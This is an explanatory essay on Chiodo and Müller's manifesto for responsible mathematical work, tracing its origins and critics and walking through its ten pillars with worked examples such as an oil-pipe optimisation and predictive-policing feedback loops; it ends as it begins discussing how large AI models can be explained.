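# Chiodo and Müller's "Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works"

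## What the manifesto is and how it grew out of earlier work

The *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works* is a guide for people who build, manage or influence products that rely on mathematics. Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller, two mathematicians then affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, released it on 15 June 2023. They use "mathematical work" to mean any product, service or research output that depends on mathematics, such as a statistical model of an epidemic, a cipher or a machine-learning system. They divide the making of such a work into ten stages, which they call pillars. The first covers the decision whether to take on the project at all, and the last covers emergencies.

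Each pillar fills two pages, opens with one or more guiding questions, and is then divided into steps, questions and checkboxes. A step is a phase of the work, a question is something the team has to answer in that phase, and a checkbox is a specific point to consider while answering. For example, the points under a question about data security include collecting less data, controlling access and keeping the protections up to date. Every checkbox ends with a short reminder in plain words, which Chiodo and Müller had found useful when talking to other mathematicians. The 2023 text has 28 steps, 67 questions and 277 checkboxes. CSER's guide to the manifesto describes the checkboxes as a minimal set covering common pitfalls, and warns users against simply ticking them off.

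Chiodo and Müller (2025) republished the manifesto in August 2025 in the *Journal for Theoretical & Marginal Mathematics Education*. In the abstract, they now refer to nine years of work instead of seven (both counted from 2016) and drop "Cambridge University" from the name of the project behind it. The structure seems unchanged, since Chiodo's (2026) topic-by-topic summary of the journal version in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* has the same ten pillars and the same number of topics, 67.

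### From a careers event to a research project

Chiodo traces the project to October 2015, when he had just joined the Cambridge mathematics faculty as a postdoctoral researcher. One of his lectures on the theory of computation was on the same day as the faculty's careers event. At the end of the lecture, he spent nine minutes telling the students that mathematicians make powerful tools and should think about who they give them to. He also told them how to answer an employer who says "if you don't do it, someone else will". The students applauded, and the next week colleagues asked him about the "25 minute talk" their students had described. He suggested a seminar series to the faculty, but almost no one was interested. On 22 April 2016 he gave the first lecture on ethics in mathematics himself.

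Students then founded a society, which has hosted most of the teaching since. Piers Bursill-Hall, the faculty's lecturer in the history of mathematics, worked on the ideas with Chiodo from 2016 to 2019. Müller joined in 2017 as a mature undergraduate and later became the society's president. In the summer of 2018 the three of them took on nine students to look for case studies, and Chiodo settled on the eight-lecture course he still gives. The Ethics in Mathematics Project also began that summer, to turn the material into papers, teaching resources and tools.

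The project's first discussion paper, *Four Levels of Ethical Engagement* (2018) by Chiodo and Bursill-Hall, sorts mathematicians by what they do about ethics. There are five levels in spite of the title, because the numbering starts at zero:

- Level 0: believing that there is no ethics in mathematics, or that the consequences are somebody else's responsibility. Chiodo thinks most mathematicians are here.
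- Level 1: realising that mathematical work raises ethical issues, and changing one's own work accordingly, for example by asking where a dataset came from.
- Level 2: speaking out to other mathematicians, whether as a colleague, a teacher or a writer.
- Level 3: taking a seat at the tables of power. This can mean joining management, advising a regulator or, in the case of the Fields Medal winner Cédric Villani, running for public office.
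- Level 4: calling out the bad mathematics of others. The Royal Statistical Society did this after a paediatrician's flawed statistics helped to convict Sally Clark of murdering her two children.

Chiodo insists that the scale measures how far an activity takes mathematicians away from their own mathematics, not how good they are. Mathematicians can jump between levels. The project has not always kept to that reading. In *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education*, Müller (2022) calls level 4 the highest level of ethical awareness. The levels have also varied. Chiodo and Müller left out level 0 in *Mathematicians and Ethical Engagement*, their 2018 article in *SIAM News*, the newspaper of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Slides on the Topos Institute's site (2023) split levels 3 and 4 into sub-levels, separating mathematicians who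 misuse mathematics from outsiders who do.

The manifesto is mainly a tool for level 1. Chiodo's examples of level-1 behaviour are checking where data comes from, asking who is paying and why, and refusing to optimise only for time and money. All three recur in the manifesto as things for a team to check.

### The eight questions of 2020

In between, Chiodo and Müller published a much shorter list in *Questions of Responsibility*, their second article for *SIAM News*. The 2020 article was about the epidemic models governments were then relying on. While helping other mathematicians with COVID-19 modelling, they had repeatedly seen teams split a large problem among separate groups, which then had trouble communicating. The list, which closes the article, has eight questions for modellers to keep in mind. Most of the manifesto's guiding questions are recognisably the same sentences with "I"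 changed to "you".

| Pillar | Question for modellers in 2020 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deciding whether to begin | None | New |
| 2. Diversity and perspectives | No. 2: Do my colleagues, my superiors and I have enough perspective, and do we understand the biases in our data and thinking? | Keeps the biases in thinking, drops those in data |
| 3. Handling data and information | No. 1: Do I have authorisation for my datasets, and are their origins moral? | Adds responsible use |
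| 4. Data manipulation and inference | None | New |
| 5. Mathematisation of the problem | No. 3: What objectives and constraints have I chosen, and what do they cost in real life? | "Costs" become "consequences"; adds other impacted parties |
| 6. Communicating and documenting | No. 4: Am I documenting my model and getting the results to those who need them? | "Model" becomes "work" |
| 7. Falsifiability and feedback loops | No. 5, in part: Are my results falsifiable? No. 6: Can I handle feedback loops and large-scale impact? | Joins the two |
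| 8. Explainable and safe mathematics | No. 5, in part: Are my results explainable? | Adds monitoring and maintenance |
| 9. Mathematical artefacts have politics | No. 7: Am I aware of the non-mathematical and political sides of my work? | Adds earning trust |
| 10. Emergency response strategies | No. 8: Do I have a non-technical plan for when things go wrong, and peers to talk to? | Adds a wider support network |

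Pillars 1 and 4 have no question of their own in the 2020 list, but both have precursors in the article. For Pillar 1, Chiodo and Müller had already warned in the body of the article against the belief that "any model is better than no model", and had pointed out that there are other ways of solving a problem. They did not turn the warning into a question, perhaps because a modeller in the middle of a pandemic rarely gets to decide whether there will be a model. The 2020 question about perspective, which corresponds to Pillar 2, also covered biases in data, but the manifesto moves that subject to Pillar 4.

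The manifesto splits the fifth question, which covered falsifiability and explainability. These are different problems, since a team may be able to test a model against data every day and still be unable to tell a patient or a judge why it produced a given number. The manifesto puts explainability in the pillar on safety and groups falsifiability with feedback loops, cycles in which a system's output changes the world that supplies its later input. That grouping makes sense because a prediction that alters behaviour also alters the evidence for or against it.

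Chiodo and Müller also changed the order. The 2020 list starts with data, while the manifesto follows the usual sequence of a project, so the decision to begin comes before the team, and the team before the data.

### Why a process and not an oath

Calls for mathematicians to swear an oath predate the project and have mostly followed disasters. After the 2008 financial crisis, Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott included a short Hippocratic oath in their *Financial Modelers' Manifesto*, which Chiodo and Müller acknowledge as a forerunner of their eight questions. In 2019 the mathematician Hannah Fry called for an oath for the whole discipline. Müller, Chiodo and the philosopher James Franklin examined the idea in *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?* (2022), from which Chiodo quotes at length. *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?* describes discouraging earlier attempts, including a 2002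 oath for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, which only 75 researchers had signed by 2009.

They argued that nobody could yet enforce a code of ethics for mathematicians, because mathematics as a whole has no body that licenses practitioners and can strike them off. It was also unclear whom a code would bind, since many mathematics graduates work as software engineers or analysts and no longer think of themselves as mathematicians. For an oath on the medical model, it is also harder to decide what the oath should say. A doctor treats a patient who is in the room and has agreed to the treatment, whereas the mathematician behind a search engine has to consider an employer, advertisers, users and many other people the product affects, whose interests conflict. The medical oath also serves as a reminder of an existing system of training, standards and disciplinary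 procedures.

Müller, Chiodo and Franklin still thought a code could serve as a reference and help a court decide whether someone had breached a duty of care. They wanted universities and companies to start with their own mission statements. Professional societies would follow with courses, an international code and complaints procedures, and an oath would come last.

The argument about enforcement does not favour the manifesto, which is just as unenforceable, since no one loses a licence for skipping one of its pillars. Its advantage is that it binds nobody, so there is no need to settle who counts as a mathematician. A data scientist or product manager can start using it immediately, and a company can adopt it without waiting for the profession to agree.

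The manifesto is also an alternative to what Chiodo calls an "endpoint-oriented" framework, which lists properties that the finished product should have, such as fairness, without explaining how to achieve them. He compares this to giving a mathematician a differential equation and explaining that any function satisfying it will do, which correctly describes the answer but doesn't help find it. Point 11 of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) similarly asks mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research "to the best of your abilities" and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary, but gives no method for the evaluation. The manifesto is an attempt to provide one. In *A Field Guide to Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo and Müller (2024) describe their approach as reverse engineering, in which they take apart the process of doing mathematics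 to find out how to do it responsibly.

The comparison with differential equations also shows a weakness in the manifesto. Anyone can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but a team that has answered all 67 questions has no such test, because Chiodo and Müller leave the answers to the team. The team still needs to get its idea of a good outcome from elsewhere, whether the law, its own values or one of the endpoint frameworks that Chiodo finds insufficient. The manifesto and those frameworks therefore seem to complement each other more than they compete.

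### The objection to the premise

All of this assumes that mathematics raises ethical questions of its own, which Kossak (2025) denies in *Is There Ethics in Mathematics?* Roman Kossak, a logician retired from the City University of New York, is answering the 2018 paper on the levels, not the manifesto. He places himself at level 0. He writes that he cares about ethical conduct but sees no issue inherent in mathematics that more general ethics would not cover. He also doubts that a course can teach anyone to behave well, and cites Heidegger, whose philosophical learning did not keep him from bad decisions. He thinks people learn from role models and that mathematicians could usefully improve general mathematical education.

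Much of Kossak's essay attacks the 2018 paper's portrait of mathematicians as shy of controversy and poor at public argument, which he finds "cartoonish and false". He studied in Warsaw in the 1970s, when the mathematics department was a centre of opposition to the government. One of his teachers, Janusz Onyszkiewicz, became the spokesman of the Solidarity trade union and later served twice as minister of defence. These examples show mathematicians acting bravely as citizens, but they are little evidence of whether a mathematician building a credit score would notice whom it harms. The 2018 paper's portrait also rests on personal observation. Müller conceded in 2022 that he knew of no survey or interview study of how mathematicians see the ethics of their discipline.

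Kossak turned to the Cambridge project's papers after reading remarks on the project in an earlier version of an essay by Alexandre Borovik, a retired Manchester mathematician. In *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics*, Borovik (2026) sets out what he calls the principal moral and ethical issues of mathematics and the "existential choices" a mathematician may face. On whether mathematics raises ethical issues, he is much closer to Chiodo than to Kossak, though he can be harsher than either. Devlin, in a column also titled *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics*, quotes his statement that mathematics "was born as a weapon of subjugation and tyrannic control".

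Chiodo and Müller have not answered Kossak in the works discussed here, but the *Field Guide* suggests a possible reply. It argues that in most cases only someone with mathematical insight can see that there is an ethical question to ask. One example uses the encryption system RSA. Alice and Bob share the modulus N but have different public exponents e₁ and e₂, which have no common factor, and a colleague sends them both the same message m. An eavesdropper who sees c₁ = m^e₁ and c₂ = m^e₂ (mod N) can find integers a and b such that a·e₁ + b·e₂ = 1, and then compute c₁^a · c₂^b = m (mod N) without either secret key. Alice and Bob do not know this is possible, so a mathematician who notices has to decide whom to tell. The decision is harder if the eavesdropper is a police analyst with a warrant, and harder still if the warrant comes from a state with a history of human rights violations.

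This seems right as far as it goes. Without the number theory there is no dilemma, because nobody knows that the messages are readable. But once the mathematician has seen the flaw, the remaining problem is a familiar one about warning people and helping the police, and Kossak could fairly say that general ethics covers it. His claim about principles therefore holds, but his conclusion that mathematicians need no training of their own does not follow from it. Doctors and engineers also apply general principles, and they still have to learn which situations in their own work test those principles.

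The two sides are a little closer on the teaching of conduct than they sound. Chiodo says that his course identifies ethical issues but does not solve them, and he leaves students to decide how to change their behaviour. But he is more hopeful than Kossak about the result, and in his last lecture he holds out the prospect of "better people doing better mathematics for a better world". Paul Ernest, a philosopher of mathematics education whom Müller quotes, noted that the project contains no theoretical ethics and relies on common sense to recognise harm. Ernest thought this was probably the right choice for undergraduates.

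A better objection to the levels concerns their tone. Pritchard (2026), in *Mathematics and Ethics*, warns of a "deficit model of ethical engagement". A scale that puts most mathematicians at zero is open to that criticism, and Kossak's irritation suggests how the zero comes across to someone who has spent a career among politically active colleagues. Even so, opinion in the profession may be moving towards Chiodo's view, since the International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration*, which assumes that mathematicians should assess the consequences of their research.

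Chiodo and Müller write for readers who already accept the premise, and they do not argue for it in the manifesto. A mathematician who thinks consequences are someone else's responsibility will find little there to change their mind. Kossak, however, could still believe that general ethics covers everything and use the 277 checkboxes as a list of the places in a mathematical project where it applies.

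## Pillars 1 to 5: the decision to begin, the team, the data and the mathematics

The first five pillars cover a project from the initial idea to a finished piece of mathematics. They contain 34 of the manifesto's 67 questions and 138 of its 277 checkboxes. Nothing in them looks like technical mathematics until the second half of Pillar 5, apart from the data work in Pillar 4.

### Pillar 1: whether to begin

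At this stage a team has to decide whether the project should exist. Chiodo and Müller ask whether it starts from a problem worth solving or from a piece of mathematics that someone wants to find a use for. The team lists who would gain and who would lose, and considers what happens if the project fails halfway. It also has to consider what harm and what good might follow from not doing the work.

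The old argument that "someone else will" do it is a claim about this counterfactual. In his course, Chiodo replies that few people can do any particular piece of specialised mathematics, so an employer may struggle to replace someone who refuses. That depends a lot on the work: a refusal from one of a handful of experts could delay a project for months, while a refusal to fit a standard regression would probably delay it by an afternoon. The check at least gets the team to estimate the effect of saying no.

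The team then looks into its funders' history, who else they pay and why they chose this team. It also asks who could end up controlling the product, possibly against the team's will. An exercise by Chiodo, Müller and Shah (2025), in *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics*, shows why this matters. Students write a program to plot two equations, with y₀ = 4000 and v₀ = 800, and have to guess where the equations come from. Most realise only after finishing that y₀ is the height of a bomber, v₀ is its speed and the curve is the path of the bomb.

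The team also works out how an irresponsible user could deliberately do harm with the product or any part of it. It has to consider solutions that use no mathematics, or that use it for only part of the problem. Mathematicians may find this check the hardest to take seriously, since it can leave them without a role in the project.

Finally, ethics needs time, money and a named person in charge. Chiodo and Müller warn that if everyone has to think about everything, nobody thinks anything through. They also claim that an unethical project will cost more in the long run, but they give no evidence, and the claim is often false for the company. Neglecting ethics can stay profitable indefinitely when the harm falls on outsiders who cannot sue or take their business elsewhere. Preventing that harm is a better reason for an ethics budget than saving the company money.

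Pillar 1 sets no threshold for stopping a project. A team could list serious harms, make someone responsible for managing them and go ahead anyway. Chiodo and Müller admit that a team may lack the breadth to judge whether its project is worthwhile, so any decision is provisional until the team has examined itself.

### Pillar 2: who is in the room

Teams miss problems that none of their members has encountered. Chiodo recalls a journalist asking a mathematician who had modelled COVID-19 in care homes why he thought the homes were shielded. "That's a good question," he answered. "We never checked." Somebody who had worked in a care home might have known. In a smaller example, students have to find the probability that Sam's child is colour-blind, given that neither of Sam's parents is. The gene is on the X chromosome, so the answer depends on Sam's sex, and a student who assumes Sam is a man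 considers only one of the two cases.

Chiodo and Müller therefore ask which skills and viewpoints the team lacks, including non-mathematical ones, and want criteria for gender, ethnicity, age and education. More than half of the pillar's questions are about what happens after hiring. The team should write down how it runs meetings and give each part of a large problem to people with the right mix of experience. It can appoint a devil's advocate to counter groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress its own doubts. People who raise problems should get time to explain them and protection from retribution, and the team needs a procedure for acting on what they report. Another check, aimed at mathematicians, is to listen to moral concerns even when a colleague cannot express them as a logical argument.

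One reminder in this pillar is the unqualified factual claim that "a diverse team produces a better output", which Chiodo repeats in 2026. The best available evidence gives this claim little support. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, searched in 13 languages and pooled 2,638 effect sizes from 615 reports. The average correlation between diversity and performance was 0.024, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that diversity accounts for about 0.06% of the variation in performance.

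The type of diversity made little difference. The correlation was 0.014 for demographic diversity such as age and gender, 0.020 for cognitive diversity such as education and personality, and 0.042 for job-related diversity such as function and tenure. For research and development teams, probably the closest match to the manifesto's readers, it was 0.058, which is still tiny. Negative results on demographic diversity also seemed less likely to be published, so the 0.014 may be too high.

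The underlying correlations vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of them lie between about −0.17 and 0.22, so diversity goes with clearly better performance in some settings and clearly worse in others. One plausible explanation is psychological safety, the shared belief that members can speak up without punishment. Wallrich and colleagues planned to test this, but too few studies reported psychological safety. They did find that diversity was somewhat more positively linked to performance in countries where people are less accepting of hierarchy, which they take as a sign that sharing authority helps.

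The reminder is therefore wrong as a general statement, but much of the pillar still holds. The pillar's second half is about the conditions that the studies did not record. The studies also mostly measured outcomes such as productivity, creativity and financial results, and a team could do well on all of these without noticing whom its product will hurt. The check for missing expertise has slightly better support than the demographic criteria, since diversity in degrees and job functions had a small but significant positive link with performance, while diversity in age and ethnicity did not. Chiodo and Müller also tell teams to value diversity for moral reasons, beyond the business case, and those reasons don't depend on a correlation with performance. Managers should probably rely on them, because Wallrich and colleagues warn that promises of better performance can undermine diversity programmes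 when the gains fail to appear.

### Pillars 3 and 4: the data

Pillar 3 is about the people behind the data, and Pillar 4 is about what the team concludes from it.

For every dataset, Chiodo and Müller want the team to trace who generated it, how and why, whom it describes, and who first owned it, legally and morally. They include moral ownership because they treat the law as a minimum. They rule out deception, "immoral scraping" and incentives worth far less than the data. A loyalty card could fail this check even if every customer had signed a valid form, because the discount may be worth far less than the customer's purchase history.

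They also want voluntary, informed consent, and tell teams to challenge anyone who argues that obtaining it is too expensive or technically impossible. Read strictly, this would stop a company from training a language model on text from the open web, since nobody asked the writers. But the manifesto asks for consent from creators and owners "where possible", and a company under commercial pressure will rely on that qualification.

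People should be able to find their data and have it removed, including from trained models "whenever possible". Removing one person's figure from a simple average is easy, because the team can subtract it from the total and divide again. A neural network spreads the influence of each record across its parameters, so deleting a record from the database doesn't change the trained model. The reliable way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the record, which can be very expensive. A team that wants to be able to remove data has to plan for it early, and at least record which data went into which model.

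Chiodo and Müller tell teams not to collect data they cannot protect. Teams should anonymise data when they collect or store it, because anyone who gets past the interface will see whatever is behind it. Administrators should be free to challenge the team's requests for data. The privacy policy has to cover what happens if the project ends or changes hands.

Pillar 4 is about preventing wrong or harmful inferences. One cause is a sample that does not match the population. Chiodo and colleagues describe measuring heights by choosing one of two groups at random and then a person within it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 people average 170 cm and the other 10 average 190 cm. The true average is 172 cm, but this method gives 180 cm because it counts the small group as half the population. A similar mismatch can occur when a product is used in different conditions from those it was trained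 in. For example, a skin-cancer model trained on clinic photographs may do badly on photographs patients take at home.

Even a perfectly representative sample can be a problem if it describes an unjust situation. A model may repeat the discrimination in past hiring decisions because it predicts them accurately. Teams therefore have to write down every bias they find, the limits of the data, and the discussions behind their decisions.

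Three checkboxes deal with labellers, the people who tag the examples a model learns from, and with the quality of their labels. Those who label toxic material need psychological support and fair pay. To improve quality, Chiodo and Müller want several people to label the same item and want labellers to be able to talk to each other. These two measures can conflict, because people who have already conferred tend to agree, and their agreement is then poor evidence of how ambiguous the item was. It would be better for them to label separately first and then discuss their disagreements.

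The last step is for the team to consider letting researchers, charities or governments reuse the data, if sharing is safe and legal and the recipient has passed a background check. One option is homomorphic encryption, which lets outsiders run calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.

Pillars 3 and 4 are in tension. Pillar 3 favours collecting as little data as possible, while Pillar 4 involves checking whether every relevant demographic group is present, which is hard for a team that never recorded ethnicity. Chiodo and Müller say that the amount of data should suit the task. The team decides whether the task includes checking for bias, although it is hard to see how they could do Pillar 4 properly if it doesn't.

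### Pillar 5: turning the problem into mathematics

Mathematisation means turning a physical or social problem into mathematical objects, objectives and constraints. This always leaves something out, and the main danger is correctly solving the wrong problem.

Some of the checks are organisational. Somebody needs to have an overview of the project and be responsible for testing its assumptions, so that nobody can pass the blame to the next group. Technical staff should have access to lawyers, ethicists and managers throughout, because Chiodo and Müller do not accept that any project has a long stretch in which a mathematician can "just be thinking about mathematics". The remaining checks concern the mathematics itself, and one exercise from the course illustrates most of them.

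### The oil pipe problem

In his first and sixth lectures, Chiodo uses a problem that Bonnie Shulman published in 2002. An oil platform stands D₁ km off a straight coast, and a refinery is on the coast, D₂ km along from the point nearest the platform. Pipe costs c₁ per km under water and c₂ per km on land. Chiodo asks for the optimal route but withholds some of the distances and costs.

Students almost always ask for the missing numbers and then do the calculus. If x is the length of pipe on land, the total cost is

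C(x) = c₂x + c₁√(D₁² + (D₂ − x)²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives cos θ = c₂/c₁, where θ is the angle between the underwater pipe and the shore. It follows that x = D₂ − D₁/tan θ.

Chiodo and colleagues give the solution only in symbols, so the figures from here on are illustrative. Let D₁ = 12 km, D₂ = 20 km, c₁ = £5 million and c₂ = £3 million. Then cos θ = 3/5 and tan θ = 4/3, so x = 20 − 9 = 11 km. The underwater section is 15 km long and the pipe costs £108 million in total.

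This route is the cheapest for the company, but the question was about the optimal one. Students seldom ask what is in the sea or on the shore. Suppose that fishing crews lose £2.8 million for every kilometre of underwater pipe. Including their loss raises the cost at sea to £7.8 million per km, so cos θ = 3/7.8 = 5/13 and x = 15 km. The new route costs the company £2 million more and saves the crews £5.6 million.

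Now suppose a turtle-nesting beach lies between 6 and 10 km from the refinery, and the team decides that no pipe may cross it. If the pipe comes ashore only once, it has to do so within 6 km of the refinery. That protects the turtles, but it makes the underwater section longer and leaves the crews worse off than under the cheapest route.

| What the team takes into account | Pipe on land | Pipe under water | Cost to company | Loss to fishing crews |
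|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost only | 11 km | 15 km | £108m | £42m |
| Construction cost and fishing | 15 km | 13 km | £110m | £36.4m |
| Construction cost, fishing and a closed beach | 6 km | 18.4 km | £110.2m | £51.6m |

The figure for fishing is open to dispute. However large the loss per kilometre, though, the best route without the beach has between 11 and 20 km of pipe on land, because at 20 km the underwater section already takes the shortest path to the shore. A route with 20 km on land would cost the company £120 million, so the team can tell the crews and the company that they are arguing over at most £12 million of extra construction.

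Including more people's losses in the calculation does not always change the best route. If households along the shore lost £1.68 million per km of land pipe, the land cost would rise to £4.68 million per km, and the ratio 4.68/7.8 would again be 3/5. If no beach were closed, the best route would then be the original one, and someone who saw only the finished pipe could not tell whether the team had considered anyone besides the company.

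The team accepted damage to fishing as a trade-off but ruled out damage to the beach. It could have done the reverse, and calculus cannot determine which choice is right. Chiodo and colleagues give a similar exercise in finance, where an investor either maximises expected utility under a cap on risk or minimises risk while keeping utility above a floor. With suitable limits both problems have the same solution, but many people prefer the first because it sounds more optimistic.

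One year a student objected, "But then this is not a mathematics problem." Chiodo points out that nobody had said it was. The task was to plan a pipe, and a full answer might be to build an offshore wind farm instead, which takes the team back to Pillar 1.

He blames the students' reaction on their training. He estimates that a mathematics graduate has done about 5,000 exercises since the last years of school, nearly all of which contain exactly the information needed to solve them. Some students race each other to the answer, although he never mentions a competition. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is one lecturer's recollection of his own classes, with no counts and no comparison group. Students in a mathematics lecture also have good reason to think the lecturer wants a mathematical answer. Giving the same problem to engineers or geographers in a neutral setting would be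 a fairer test.

### True results and small choices

Chiodo and Müller warn against telling people that something is "provably true" without saying under what conditions. The pipe formula is provably true only for certain values. If the refinery were 5 km along the coast instead of 20, the formula would give x = 5 − 9 = −4 km of pipe on land. The cheapest route would then be a straight underwater pipe of 13 km.

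A negative length is easy to spot, but some invalid answers look plausible. In another exercise by Chiodo and colleagues, two players take turns flipping a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the first to get heads wins. The player who starts wins with probability 1/(2 − p). At p = 0 the formula gives 1/2, which looks like a fair game, but nobody can win because the coin never lands heads.

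A result can also be true within its model and still do harm if people treat it as a decision. Chiodo presents a model of an epidemic in which a drug cuts the mortality rate from 3/5 to 2/5, but the surviving population falls from 4/5 of the original to 3/5 because patients who live longer have more time to infect others. A health minister who cared only about the number of survivors might withhold the drug. That would neglect doctors' duty to each patient and overlook options the model omits, such as giving the drug and isolating the patients.

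Smaller choices can matter just as much. Chiodo and colleagues ask for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord, and the word "random" does not settle which is right. They also model blood flowing through an artery, where the pressure needed for a given flow varies with the inverse fourth power of the radius. A layer of cholesterol a tenth as thick as the radius raises the pressure by about half, and a 5% error in measuring the radius changes the result by roughly a fifth, which could determine whether a patient is treated or sent home.

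Such choices also add up. Few reviewers would query a decision that raises a result by 3%, but ten such decisions together raise it by 34%. Chiodo and Müller therefore ask teams to justify their distributions, loss functions, boundary conditions and even programming language, first individually and then in combination. They tell teams to develop a method for this but do not suggest one. The obvious method is a sensitivity analysis, in which the team reruns the model with other defensible choices and reports how much the result changes. For the oil pipe, that would mean giving the company a range of routes and stating whose losses were counted in choosing each one.

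## Pillars 6 to 10: documentation, failure, safety, politics and emergencies

The remaining five pillars contain 33 questions and 139 checkboxes. They mostly deal with what happens when other people take over the mathematics, use it or are affected by it.

### Pillar 6: communicating and documenting

Chiodo and Müller want teams to record why they made each choice as well as what they chose. In the oil pipe example, the route-planning program might contain the condition x ≤ 6, which keeps the pipe off the turtles' beach. An engineer who inherits the program without an explanation of the condition could delete it, which would save the company £2.2 million but run the pipe across the beach. A one-sentence note that the condition protects the turtles would probably prevent this.

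Documents go out of date, so the team should decide in advance which changes, such as a new use for the product, require a rewrite. It also needs handover documents for when people leave, and explanations clear enough for an outsider to audit the assumptions. Chiodo and Müller encourage teams to discuss what did not work, which published mathematics usually leaves out.

The manifesto gives ethical concerns special treatment. People need a safe way to raise them, nobody should be able to alter the record improperly, and everyone, especially new staff, should have access to it. These aims can conflict. A junior analyst who suspects her manager of hiding a fault may not want to record her suspicion where the manager will read it. A contact outside the team could solve this by entering concerns without names. A company's lawyers may also dislike the record, since it could later prove that the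 company knew about a problem.

The team should talk to domain experts throughout the project, not only at the beginning and end. The experts need not be academics and can include users. The two sides may use the same words differently. A statistician calls an effect "significant" when chance is unlikely to explain it, but a nurse uses the word to mean "important".

Teams also have to tell everyone affected about the product's risks, in language they understand. Chiodo and Müller warn that even accurate communication can do harm. For example, a correct report that a bank is short of cash could start a run that causes the bank to fail.

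### Pillar 7: failure, scale and feedback

Before a team can detect failure, it has to define what a wrong output is. This is easy for a rain forecast, which anyone can check the next day, but harder for a model that decides who gets a loan, because nobody finds out whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Chiodo and Müller ask teams to identify errors that are hard to detect and to say where they cannot measure how well the model matches reality.

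A bug in a widely used model can become a weakness of a whole society. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all buy the same model, all five reject one in ten, although no lender has become less accurate.

People also adapt to a system. They may learn to game it, or start behaving badly because it rewards them for it. The team has to keep watching for this after release, and for feedback loops.

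### Predictive policing with an urn

The pillar's reading list includes *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), whose model of police patrols that follow recorded crime can be worked by hand. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. Crime in the other district goes unrecorded.

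Suppose a visit to either district uncovers a crime 10% of the time, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn then has two red balls and one black, so the officer goes to A two days out of three, and the next recorded crime is twice as likely to come from A as from B.

After two recorded crimes, the possible splits are 3:1, 2:2 and 1:3, each with probability 1/3. After 100, every split from 1:101 to 101:1 is equally likely. In the long run, there is a 50% chance that one district gets more than three quarters of the patrols, even though crime is the same in both. In general, if the urn starts with r red and b black balls, A's long-run share follows a Beta(r, b) distribution.

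Starting with more data makes the result less random but preserves any imbalance in the old records. Ensign and colleagues took starting counts of 609 and 379 from past incidents in two regions of Oakland, California. Even if crime were equal in both regions, the urn would stay close to a 62% to 38% split.

If the rates differ slightly, with 10% in A and 11% in B, patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of their time in B. But Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols. The numbers of balls grow like two savings accounts with different interest rates, where the one with the higher rate ends up with almost all the money.

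However, the urn can take a very long time to approach this limit. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour needs about 37 years of daily visits before B's share reaches 60%. Over a police officer's career, early luck could matter more than the difference in crime. The urn shifted much faster in the Oakland simulation, where the estimated rate of drug use was 31% higher in one region than in the other, patrols found several incidents a day and old records gradually disappeared. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the region with more drug use, although only 56.7% of the crime happened there.

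Real police records also include crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where the patrols are. The last two rows of the table use Ensign and colleagues' formula for a record that weights both sources equally.

| Crime rates in A and B | Source of records | B's share of crime | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | Patrols | 50% | Random |
| 10% and 11% | Patrols | 52.4% | 100% |
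| 10% and 11% | Patrols and residents | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 20% | Patrols and residents | 66.7% | 73.2% |

Residents' reports therefore remove most of the distortion when the rates are similar, but less when they differ a lot. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they do not.

They propose discarding records from a district in proportion to how often patrols go there. Suppose both districts have a rate of 10%, and the officer makes 90 visits to A and 10 to B. The officer will find about nine crimes in A and one in B. Dropping 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves an average of 0.9 for each, which correctly reflects the equal crime rates. The police can do this without changing the prediction software. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program, the corrected predictions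 were noisy but centred on roughly the right ratio. The method may fail if patrols do not find crime at its true rate, for example because officers search people more often in one district.

If a police force checks a crime-prediction model against its own records, the model will seem accurate because officers keep finding crime where it sends them. Sending some patrols to randomly chosen districts could provide a fairer test.

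### Pillar 8: explainable and safe mathematics

Before release, the team writes down what the system should do and must not do. The team then tests it for strange or harmful behaviour, restricts where people can use it and adds failsafes. The system should also withhold answers that the team knows are uncertain. For example, a skin-cancer model could reject a blurred photograph and refer the patient to a doctor.

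Chiodo and Müller tell teams to choose interpretable methods when the loss of performance is "not significant". They do not define "significant", and a lender and a rejected applicant could easily disagree about how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. Chiodo and Müller also want outsiders to be able to audit the system and, where possible, the team and its processes.

After release, staff and the people affected need ways to report problems, and a whistleblower policy should protect staff who report them. Maintenance requires people with the power to force changes, and no part of the system should depend on a single expert. The team decides how long it will maintain the product and tries to keep enough control to correct it. Developers who let anyone download a model give up much of that control because they cannot recall the copies.

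### Explaining large AI models

Under another checkbox, teams should understand how their system makes individual decisions. A team can trace the oil company's cheapest route back to two distances and two prices, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model, whose answers come from calculations with billions of numbers set by training.

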